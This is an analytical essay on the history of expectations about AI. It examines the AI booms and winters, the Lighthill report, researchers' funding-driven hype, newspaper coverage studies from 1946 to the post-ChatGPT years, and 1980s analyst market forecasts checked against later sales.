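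In Garvey's account, the first boom begins with a talk that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell gave in 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. The US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), created in 1958, became the main funder of American AI research. When the promised machines had not appeared by the early 1970s, the agency cut its support. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec recalled that groups' contracts fell from two million dollars a year "to almost nothing".

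The second boom began with expert systems and with Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year computing programme with a budget of $500 million. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA planned to spend $1 billion, and Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. By the end of the 1980s, expert systems had disappointed their buyers.

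A warning given during that boom is strong evidence for this account because it could not have relied on hindsight. At a panel in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. He imagined that within five years the American programme would collapse, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. Much of this happened, and Mitchell remembers being advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications in 1990.

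The evidence for the earlier collapse is weaker. Moravec's contracts may have shrunk because ARPA was disappointed, but Haigh points instead to a 1973 law in which Congress, worried about military influence over universities, prohibited the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. ARPA could have cut projects to comply with the law without changing its expectations about when machines would think.

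The choice of quotations can also make the early years look more uniform than they were. Mitchell cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as an optimist who in 1961 expected laboratories to produce, in 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". Muehlhauser quotes him as a sceptic who said in the same year that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success", and who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. These statements may not contradict each other, since a robot can impress an audience without having human intelligence, but quoting only one of them would misrepresent Shannon's views.

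### Human-level AI or useful programs

Muehlhauser skimmed or read several histories of AI and looked up many of the predictions in their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed it as possible within the next few decades. He thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about programs that could do one narrow job well enough to sell.

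Two articles in *Fortune* magazine support this. The first, from 1982, opens with the question of whether AI researchers are on the threshold of a breakthrough that could rank with the Industrial Revolution. But most of the article is about the difficulty of getting even simple programs to work, and it concludes that raising computer thought above "the idiot level" will take several breakthroughs and many years. Someone who only counted optimistic phrases in the opening would misclassify it as a forecast of thinking machines. In the second article, from 1984, the same journalist called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but also reported that Minsky and another leading researcher, Roger Schank, thought the programs relied on twenty-year-old techniques.

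Cyc, a large project from the 1980s, doesn't fit Muehlhauser's description. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh describes how Doug Lenat set out to give a computer everyday knowledge of the world. Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of facts would take about 2,000 person-years, after which he expected the system to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He was expecting something much broader than an expert system, but because he estimated the amount of work instead of giving a date, a search for predicted arrival dates could easily miss his forecast.

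The claim that researchers lost confidence after 1973 depends largely on their later recollections. Crevier wrote in 1993 that older researchers had gradually realised in the 1970s that their schedule was far too optimistic. The lack of published predictions in those years fits this account, but it could also mean that optimists had learned to keep quiet. The typical researcher may not have been very confident to begin with, since the median answer in the 1972 poll was already fifty years. The change after 1973 could mostly have been in what a few prominent people were willing to publish.

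### The dispute over the first AI winter

Several writers date an AI winter from about 1974 to 1980. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who wrote a history of the field, instead described 1975 to 1985 as AI's "boomtimes". He acknowledged that basic research had run into difficulties, but thought the promise of useful applications had kept up overall funding from government and industry.

Haigh goes further and argues that the first AI winter never happened. He uses the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its approximate yearly growth was:

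1969 to 1973: 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19%

1973 to 1978: (3,500 / 1,241)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 23%

SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, grew slightly faster in the supposed winter than before it. The whole ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh adds that nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. He also checked Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large body of English text. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled in the mid-1960s, usually considered a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

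These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but poor evidence about funding. Haigh has no series for AI funding in the 1970s, and he accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. People from those laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, which could explain why a bad decade for a few institutions came to be remembered as a bad decade for the field. The figures also do not show what the new members expected, since someone who thought human-level AI was a century away could still have joined to learn about a program for diagnosing infections.

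Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

| Account | High points | Low points | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garvey | Late 1950s to 1960s, then the 1980s | From the early 1970s, then the late 1980s to 1997 | Promises and government programmes |
| Muehlhauser | 1956 to 1973 for human-level AI, early 1980s for expert systems | After 1973 for human-level AI | Published predictions and earlier histories |
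| Nilsson | 1975 to 1985 | None in the 1970s for the field as a whole | Overall funding and excitement |
| Haigh | Steady growth in the 1970s, then a boom in the 1980s | Late 1980s to about 2010 | Membership and word counts |

In 1977, the field could have been gaining members while its best-known laboratories lost funding and its researchers avoided predicting human-level machines. Muehlhauser's evidence is the most relevant to a history of when people expected such machines to arrive, because it concerns their predictions. A series based on membership or funding would put the turning points in different years.

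Haigh has no doubt that a winter followed the 1980s boom. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often as at its peak. Newspaper coverage also fell after 1987. Companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. Digital Equipment Corporation, whose expert systems were the most famous, had 59 technical staff maintaining them by 1989.

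Even this winter was uneven. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the United States, a 1991 model curriculum included AI and robotics among the ten subjects every computer science student should study. According to a summary in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the loss of faith in the dominant methods also made room for new ideas.

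### The Lighthill report

In the familiar account, the British mathematician James Lighthill did much to end the first AI boom. The Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, asked him for an independent assessment of AI, which he submitted in 1972. The *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) contains his assessment and replies from other scientists.

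Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the bridge between them, mostly building robots. He found respectable progress in automation and brain research, though it had often fallen short of expectations, and reported a widespread feeling that the bridge was "even more disappointing". The case for AI as a single field depended on that bridge, so this was a serious criticism, but Lighthill did not reject everything that people called AI.

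Lighthill described his report as a "highly personal view" that he had formed in two months as an outsider. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer, although the report looked independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one but leaves open how much it influenced him. An estimate of his expenses in the papers covers 39 full days of work at £12.60 a day.

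Haigh makes the stronger claim that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Michie polled computer scientists about the future of machine intelligence in 1972, while his laboratory was under threat. The long timelines they gave would not have helped him defend it, which makes it less likely that he slanted the poll in his own favour.

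British opinion may have begun to turn against AI before 1973, the year historians often give for the change. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, was already writing to Lighthill about the report in September 1971. If the council was already sceptical then, the report publicised existing doubts and gave them authority. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes the report's purpose as helping the council decide on requests for money, so the report is better evidence of a funder's views than of AI researchers' views.

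Accounts of the Lighthill report's effects also conflict. An overview published with the archived text describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics that lasted almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and a review by two other scientists that year recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. One of them, Roger Needham, had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so he can't have recommended this out of hostility to the report. Haigh finds it unclear whether the report caused funding to fall in other countries.

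### Promises made to win money

Sociologists of expectations study what a prediction accomplishes as well as whether it comes true. A promise can attract money, recruit staff or persuade a government to act, and the person making it knows this. Belsunces Gonçalves cites research suggesting that vague promises survive disappointment better than narrow ones, because their makers can adjust or rename them. By this reasoning, a promise of "machines that think" should outlast a promise of "a chess champion by 1967".

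In 1958, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that Simon and Newell's predictions were magnificent but "not scientific writing". They replied that they wanted some intellectual leaders to pay attention to developments that they judged to be "only a decade off". Garvey argues that this worked, and that the predictions helped persuade ARPA to fund the field. Simon and Newell also said in their reply that they believed their predictions, which is compatible with wanting to influence people.

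The pressure to win funding can nevertheless lead people to say things they don't believe. Moravec recalled that researchers who had delivered less than they promised ARPA felt that they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was hard to get. If Moravec and Winston were right, forecast dates taken from grant proposals could show growing optimism while the applicants were becoming more pessimistic.

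Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, asked different audiences to respond differently to Japan's Fifth Generation project. According to Garvey, he praised the project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981 and called for international collaboration, then returned to the United States and toured computer science departments to warn them about the threat from Japan. His technical forecast may have been the same both times, since the project could be a threat only if it had a good chance of succeeding.

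*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) provides evidence about more ordinary researchers, drawing on documents from earlier periods of hype and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly conducted between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. They also worried that hype would harm their work by making people expect, or fear, more than they could deliver. In a later talk, *To have done with AI and Internet Summer/Winter Narratives*, Galanos explained that the interviewees included some historical figures as well as recent ones, which allowed comparison of views of AI then and now.

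Interviews with twenty-five people in one country cannot show how common exaggeration was in the 1960s, and people may admit to a slight exaggeration more readily than to a large one. Still, the interviews make it harder to dismiss Moravec's story as one man's resentment. Galanos also rejects the idea of AI winters, arguing that AI is a bundle of technologies, some of which keep developing while confidence in others falls, and that the metaphor of seasons suggests that collapses must recur. In Galanos's view, hype moves from one group to another, for example when researchers rename their work or when people outside the field take up the subject.

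Incentives can also make people sound more pessimistic than they are. A researcher who followed the advice Mitchell received in 1990 would have hidden her interest in AI, whatever she thought about its future. If people overstate their hopes in a boom and understate them in a slump, their published statements will vary more than their beliefs.

### The researchers who gave no date

According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of when human-level machines would arrive. He thinks most early AI scientists may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky, but he looked for further pessimistic forecasts from them and found none. Letters and private reports in archives can fill some of the gaps, but only where researchers wrote their opinions down.

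Some records survive of people who doubted rapid progress. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines could not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He said this would leave about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that the period might be "10 or 500". At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. When Minsky bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

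Historians can also misjudge which doubts were reasonable at the time, because they know what happened later. Muehlhauser was impressed by *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and guessed that he would have found it compelling then. He admits he can't be sure, because he can't read it without knowing what happened over the next fifty years. This is look-ahead leakage, in which knowledge of later events affects how someone reads or scores an older text.

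The closest thing to an opinion poll from those years may have been a chart that Shannon described at the same 1961 panel. His friend Ed Moore had arranged many of the scientists working with computers along a line, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought the machines were already close to thinking. Moore had placed Shannon "a little left of center", slightly towards the second group. Shannon mentioned no dates on the chart, but it would show the spread of opinion among people who published no predictions. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy.

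## Newspaper archives

Newspapers wrote about thinking machines long before anyone polled researchers or the public about them, so their archives cover years that surveys miss. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) gives yearly figures based on *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz chose that newspaper because they thought no other collection showed how a general audience thought about AI as far back. Their study is the main model for later work on AI in the news, although it mostly measures attention or mood rather than expectations.

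### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz downloaded more than 3 million articles, split them into paragraphs, and kept those that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. Paragraphs suited the task better than sentences or whole articles. A sentence about a backlash against "its advancement" doesn't show what is advancing, and a reader can overlook the one passage about AI in a long article.

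Three workers on Mechanical Turk then rated each paragraph, at 15 cents per rating. They scored its relevance to AI and its attitude to AI's future, from pessimistic to optimistic, on five-point scales. They also marked any of eight hopes and seven concerns that it expressed, such as better healthcare or the loss of human control. Fast and Horvitz averaged the scores, dropped paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less, and grouped the rest by article. An article with an average attitude above 3 counted as optimistic, and one below 3 as pessimistic. Because the newspaper's size changed over the years, they divided the number of AI articles in each year by that year's total number of articles.

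The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Suppose two people had labelled paragraphs at random, each choosing "optimistic" five times out of seven, which is roughly the overall proportion. They would have agreed this often:

(5/7)² + (2/7)² ≈ 59%

The label on any single article is therefore unreliable, though some of the errors cancel out in yearly totals.

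Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers needed to tick the box for a hope or concern before it counted. They tested this on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked. Precision is the share of labelled paragraphs that are labelled correctly, and recall is the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that are labelled. The last column applies their figures to 100 paragraphs with at least one vote.

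| Votes required | Precision | Recall | Correct labels per 100 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 81 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 48 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 15 |

Fast and Horvitz accepted labels with a single vote because some concerns were rare. They found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Requiring two votes would have removed every wrong label, but also 41% of the right ones, leaving too few mentions to show a trend.

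The recall of 1.00 is true by definition, since the researchers checked only paragraphs that somebody had ticked, and they acknowledge that the real figure is lower. Military uses are also fairly easy to recognise, so the workers may have made more mistakes with vaguer concerns. Mistakes that were equally common in every year would raise the figures without creating a false trend.

### Attention, mood and expected progress

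The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Result | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles that discuss AI | Lowest in 1995, with a sharp rise from late 2009 | Attention |
| Optimistic and pessimistic articles | Two to three times as many optimistic ones throughout | Mood |
| Fear of losing control of AI | More than tripled since the 1980s as a share of AI articles | Mood |
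| Fear for jobs | Sharp rise in the last years | Mood |
| Complaints about lack of progress | Highest in 1988, then lower, with a small recent rise | Judgements of progress |

Fast and Horvitz defined optimism about AI more broadly than as an expectation of fast progress. Their definition includes both excitement about a technical breakthrough and approval of AI's effects, such as the time that a self-driving car would save. If a journalist wrote in 1990 that expert systems would never amount to much, and another wrote in 2015 that machines might soon escape human control, both articles would count as pessimistic, even though the first journalist expected very little of AI and the second expected a great deal.

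The complaints about lack of progress come closest to expressing an expectation. They peaked in 1988, when expert systems were disappointing their buyers, which agrees with other evidence of a slump. But they concern progress up to the date of the article, and a writer who is disappointed with that progress can still be hopeful about the next ten years. Many of the recent articles with this label also look back at earlier disappointments, so the small rise before 2016 may not mean that journalists had become impatient again.

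None of the measures includes an arrival date. Fast and Horvitz write that the growing fear of losing control suggests more of the public believed dangerous AI might soon be possible. The workers recorded whether a paragraph expressed this fear but not when the danger would arrive, so the data don't support "soon".

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review, also simplifies the study's findings, describing a shift from largely optimistic coverage to more critical reporting. Several specific worries grew, but optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones at the end of the period.

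### Electronic brains

Fast and Horvitz had the full text of *The New York Times* only from 1986, so their series begins near the end of the expert-systems boom. For 1956 to 1986 they had short abstracts of the articles. Only 40 abstracts mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. In the abstracts from the 1950s, "robot" mostly referred to guided missiles. These numbers are too small for a yearly series, and work on the early press has relied on reading a few articles closely.

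In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) studied how American newspapers introduced the public to electronic computers in February 1946, when the US Army unveiled a machine called ENIAC. She collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles, and examined the nouns, adjectives and verbs in their headlines. Many headline writers called the machine a brain or a robot. One in Philadelphia wrote "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". ENIAC did arithmetic. At the press conference, it calculated a shell's path in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would have taken to reach its target.

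The people who built and used such machines objected. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told a reporter that it did not replace original human thinking. When the London *Times* called it an electronic brain, the British physicist D. R. Hartree complained in a letter, which the newspaper printed under a heading that included the words "A Misleading Term". The headlines are therefore poor evidence of what the experts of 1946 expected. They are also limited evidence of what journalists expected, because most describe a machine that already existed and do not forecast a better one.

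Martin argues that this language shaped public opinion for decades, raising expectations and then causing disillusionment when computers failed to meet them. By 1971 a *New York Times* journalist was reporting that the computer had been less useful than some supporters had supposed, but also far less harmful than its detractors claimed.

As further evidence, Martin cites surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which a significant number of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. Their answers closely resemble the headlines, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. She has no survey from before 1946, and none that compares people who had read such headlines with people who hadn't. The articles she studied also came from court documents that included the personal papers of Mauchly and another computer pioneer, and she had to assume that these articles were typical of press coverage.

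*Imagining the thinking machine* (2021) analysed articles about AI in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the early 1970s, and found that they promoted a powerful myth of a machine that would perfectly simulate the human mind. This myth is closer to an expectation than the 1946 headlines were, because the machine it described did not yet exist. But both magazines were for scientists, engineers and technologists, so they are weak evidence of what most people were reading.

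### Coverage after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. It uses 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India, and leaves out sites that require a subscription. A program labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

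The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, slightly more than a sixfold increase, although Ryazanov and colleagues call it tenfold in their abstract. The real increase may have been smaller, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related description rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of this rise may be because articles mentioned AI a third more often after the release, which gave each one more chances to include a danger. But danger-related descriptions also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all descriptions, which more frequent mentions of AI can't explain. Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later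 ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%.

Much of the new writing about danger concerned fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. A teacher who worries about essays written by ChatGPT is worrying about a program that already exists, and may have no opinion about human-level AI. Sentences about vague or very broad threats also became about twice as common. Some may reflect a belief that much more powerful systems were coming, but Ryazanov and colleagues didn't record when the writers expected them.

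Sanguinetti and Palomo found a similar change with an "AI anxiety index" for newspaper headlines. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), coverage increased and became more negative after ChatGPT's launch. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the rise in anxiety was driven by regional newspapers, which a study of one national newspaper would have missed.

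*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% of all *Wall Street Journal* articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. This share would have risen even if every kind of AI coverage had grown equally, so it doesn't show whether the coverage became more fearful. Measuring that would require the share of AI articles that discussed risks, which is how Fast and Horvitz calculated their figures.

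The mood of AI coverage can also depend on a newspaper's general style. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to identify the moral of each article about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 in 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles drew cautionary morals more often than the others. The models also rated 33.1% of the North American articles as negative, compared with between 12.8% and 14.7% in the other regions. But among articles from the same North American outlets that only mentioned AI or matched the search by accident, the share rated negative was even higher, at 40.8%.

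When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. They conclude that a broader habit of negative reporting largely explains the gap. The adjustment may go too far, because warning about AI makes an article more negative, and removing the effect of sentiment therefore removes some of the concern about AI that they wanted to measure. The comparison with articles on other subjects is better evidence, since it shows that North American newspapers were no more negative about AI than about other things.

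Researchers have studied expectations less than mood. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, looked for hype, disappointment and tempered expectation in three leading American dailies. They found a cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses and current effects than in speculative futures. If this is typical, such newspapers contain few predictions of when AI advances will arrive. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025) identified "AI Boom vs. Bubble" as one of eight common themes in 300 articles from 2024. This theme concerns the future, but a bubble in share prices can burst even if the technology keeps improving.

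João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their finding as "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. This expectation has no date, so it would fit equally well in an article by someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 or in 2100.

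### Missing articles and changing words

Ryazanov and colleagues point out that *The New York Times* is the main source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies. Those studies partly describe the same articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A single reporter can also have a large influence. In a sample of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets, Cade Metz wrote more than 200.

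The choice of sources also affects when the boom in AI coverage appears to start. Fast and Horvitz put it in 2009, but several studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review put it between 2014 and 2016. One of those studies found that about 40% of mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came in the final year. Another found that coverage declined after 2018. According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), most of this research covers countries in the Global North, such as the United States, Britain and Germany, so it can't be used to date a change in worldwide opinion.

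The words for the technology have changed as well. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss a 1946 article about an electronic brain and could miss a 1985 article about expert systems. The *New York Times* headline in Martin's collection was the comparatively sober "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Journalists can also attach the same hopes to different terms. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) found that they described both big data and generative AI as revolutionary. If a series counts only mentions of generative AI, hopes already expressed about big data will look new.

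Short search terms, by contrast, return many irrelevant articles. Piper and Pearman's search for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. Their filter, which was good but not perfect, identified only 8,924 of these (19%) as mainly about AI. If passing mentions become more common over time, an unfiltered count will exaggerate the growth in serious coverage.

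Archives have gaps for practical reasons too. Some include only abstracts for older articles, and researchers who can't get past a paywall leave out the newspapers behind it. A newer problem is that AI writes some of the text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used a detection program and found signs of AI writing in 5.51% of *The Washington Post*'s opinion articles, compared with 0.55% of its recent news. These shares are small, but a researcher would most naturally look in opinion articles for a writer's own expectations.

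### Whose views newspapers print

Companies and governments often supply the material for news stories. ENIAC's sponsors held their press conference partly to answer critics and to win public support for spending on the next machine. In the 1950s, when people began to fear that electronic brains would take their jobs, computer manufacturers ran a large publicity campaign against the idea. The campaign, described in an article from Penn State, included testimony before Congress. Coverage from those years that presents computers as harmless tools may therefore partly reflect the manufacturers' campaign.

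The pattern has continued. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) cites an analysis of six mainstream British outlets which found that industry led the debate, ahead of academics and politicians. Vicsek and colleagues found that American articles were more positive when the only people discussing a product were its developers or vendors. *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, from Middle East AI News, describes a study of 12,000 articles from 2025 by CARMA, a media analysis company. Chief executives appeared in more than one in ten of the articles and were the most consistently positive commentators. Positive coverage tended to follow product launches, conferences and investment announcements.

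Reprinting can inflate counts of optimistic articles. Of the 15,539 articles that Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved, 4,827 were copies or near-copies of others. Some were the same page found with two search terms, but the researchers also mention that outlets commonly republish articles under new headlines. If ten sites carry the same report of a company's announcement, a simple count will include ten optimistic articles, even though the optimism came from one press office.

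Even an article that a journalist researched independently shows the journalist's view or the view of the people quoted. To check whether their findings applied more widely, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and used it to find the fear of losing control in comments on the discussion website Reddit from 2010 to 2015. The fear became more common there too. But people on Reddit often discuss news articles, so the two sources aren't independent, and Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public. News and social media also differ on some subjects. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of language models in health, found that the news and the research press were more likely than social media to raise the question of who is accountable for the technology.

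Newspapers might still shape opinion even if they don't reflect it, but *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) notes that studies of the media's influence have found small to moderate effects, despite theories that predict large ones.

### News and polls in the same years

News coverage of AI rose sharply after 2009, but the available surveys don't show that researchers began to expect human-level AI sooner over the same period. The median date was 2050 among the most-cited AI authors in 2012 and 2013, and 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which used a stricter definition. The public's expected dates for those years are unknown. The 2017 Pew survey, in which 72% of Americans were worried about machines doing many human jobs, allows a rough comparison between public mood and news coverage. It came shortly after a long period in which optimistic articles about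 AI in *The New York Times* had outnumbered pessimistic ones. But the Pew question was only about jobs, and fears for jobs were also rising in the newspaper.

News and polls moved together most clearly around the release of ChatGPT. The number of articles rose sixfold between late 2022 and the spring of 2023, researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner. ChatGPT could have caused all three changes, but a rise in the number of articles can't be converted into a change in expected dates.

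News coverage of AI does match search interest. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* found correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 between the share of articles mentioning AI in Brazil and the United States and Google searches for AI. Both series grew strongly after 2022, and any two series that rise together will have a high correlation. The result still suggests that people were looking up AI at roughly the time journalists were writing about it.

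Media coverage has matched the public's mood less well. In 2025 CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets and found that the media overstated the public's excitement in most of them. In the first half of 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive, signs of trust in AI fell from 35% to 26% in the media. Among the public, trust overtook excitement as the most common response to AI for the first time, at 33% to 29%. The press seems to have become more distrustful of AI without a similar change among the public, though CARMA has published only a short series so far.

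Newspaper tone and public opinion match better in comparisons between regions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that people in North America and Europe have lower expectations of AI and are more sceptical than people in Southeast Asia, and North American newspapers are also more negative about AI than those in China, India and the Middle East. But Piper and Pearman found the same negativity in North American articles on other subjects, so the newspapers' tone may have little to do with their readers' doubts about AI.

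## Analyst reports, company statements and bond prices

Market researchers in the 1980s sold forecasts of how much money AI would make. DM Data, a consulting firm in Arizona, estimated the expert-systems industry's 1985 revenue at $74 million and forecast $140 million for 1986, $245 million for 1987 and $810 million for 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office* reported these figures in 1986 and said software makers thought that year's forecast was likely to come true. It called the later forecasts much more speculative, because long-range forecasts for other new technologies had often been far too optimistic.

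Other forecasts were higher than DM Data's. The Government of Canada (1985) thought the world market for expert systems could top $1.2 billion within five years, about 50% more than DM Data expected for 1990. The research firm International Resource Development expected revenue from all AI hardware, software and services to grow from $70 million in 1983 to $8 billion within ten years, according to *IRD Report*, a message that Laws (1983) posted to an online discussion group. The Associated Press (1986) reported that the consultants Arthur D. Little expected "thinking" computers, meaning machines that imitate human reasoning, to be a $126 billion business by 2005 and part of almost every car, home and office.

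### Forecasts and later sales

Two later sources allow a rough check. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a US government study, estimated the 1993 market. KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* reported figures from another research firm, BCC, which put the world market at $11.9 billion in 2002 and expected growth of 12.2% a year. At that rate, the market in 2005 would have been:

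$11.9 billion × 1.122³ ≈ $16.8 billion

| Forecaster | What it forecast | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, 1983 | All AI | $8 billion by 1993 | About $900 million worldwide in 1993 |
| DM Data, 1986 | Expert systems | $810 million in 1990 | Slightly over $200 million for all AI vendors in North America in 1993 |
| Arthur D. Little, 1986 | "Thinking" computers | $126 billion by 2005 | About $17 billion in 2005, based on BCC's figures |

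The first forecast was about nine times too high, and the last was more than seven times too high. DM Data had expected the revenue of expert-systems companies to pass $200 million in 1987, but six years later the combined revenue of all AI vendors in North America was only slightly more than that.

These comparisons are imprecise because each firm defined AI differently. The 1993 figure for vendors covers only sales and licence fees, which made up about a third of the North American market. BCC included decision support systems, a broad category that a stricter analyst might have left out. But differences in definition would have to be very large to explain errors of this size.

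The estimates also show that a market can grow quickly and still fall short of expectations. International Resource Development's forecast implied growth of about 61% a year. If its figure for 1983 and the government's figure for 1993 are roughly comparable, AI revenue actually grew by about 29% a year, or thirteenfold in a decade, even though much of that decade fell within an AI winter.

Most of these forecasts are about sales, so we cannot derive arrival dates for human-level machines from them. Arthur D. Little's estimate comes closer because it describes what the machines would do, but a computer can imitate some human reasoning without reaching human level.

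The research firm INPUT changed the emphasis of its AI publications between 1985 and 1989. *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) included a chart titled "AI Market Exploding" and recommendations for vendors. INPUT's study of Western Europe (1986) described the AI market as "small and immature", which is compatible with fast growth. For *Artificial Intelligence Markets Roundtable* (1989), INPUT's researchers telephoned 40 users of expert systems, mostly in finance, and asked what was working and what wasn't. This change suggests that customers' experience had become more important than the size of the future market, though the three publications had different purposes and readers.

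### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner, an American research and consulting company, has published a chart called the hype cycle since 1995. It shows a single curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and climbs gently to a "plateau of productivity". Each year Gartner's analysts decide where on the curve to put dozens of technologies.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle curve according to their own judgement of how other people feel about it. The vertical axis has no units, and Gartner has changed its label from "visibility" to "expectations", which means something different. The chart also can't show whether technologies really go through a peak and a trough, because the analysts have to place every technology on the same curve. The names of the entries change too, so anyone following AI over thirty years would have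 to combine separate entries for expert systems, machine learning and generative AI.

A symbol beside each technology shows how many years Gartner thinks it needs to reach the plateau, for example "two to five" or "five to ten". This is more useful because a historian can check it later. But the plateau means widespread use, so these are forecasts of adoption, not of capability.

### How researchers score earnings calls

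Publicly traded companies usually hold an earnings call every three months, in which executives present the company's results and answer questions from financial analysts. Researchers can use transcripts of these regular calls to compare thousands of companies over many years.

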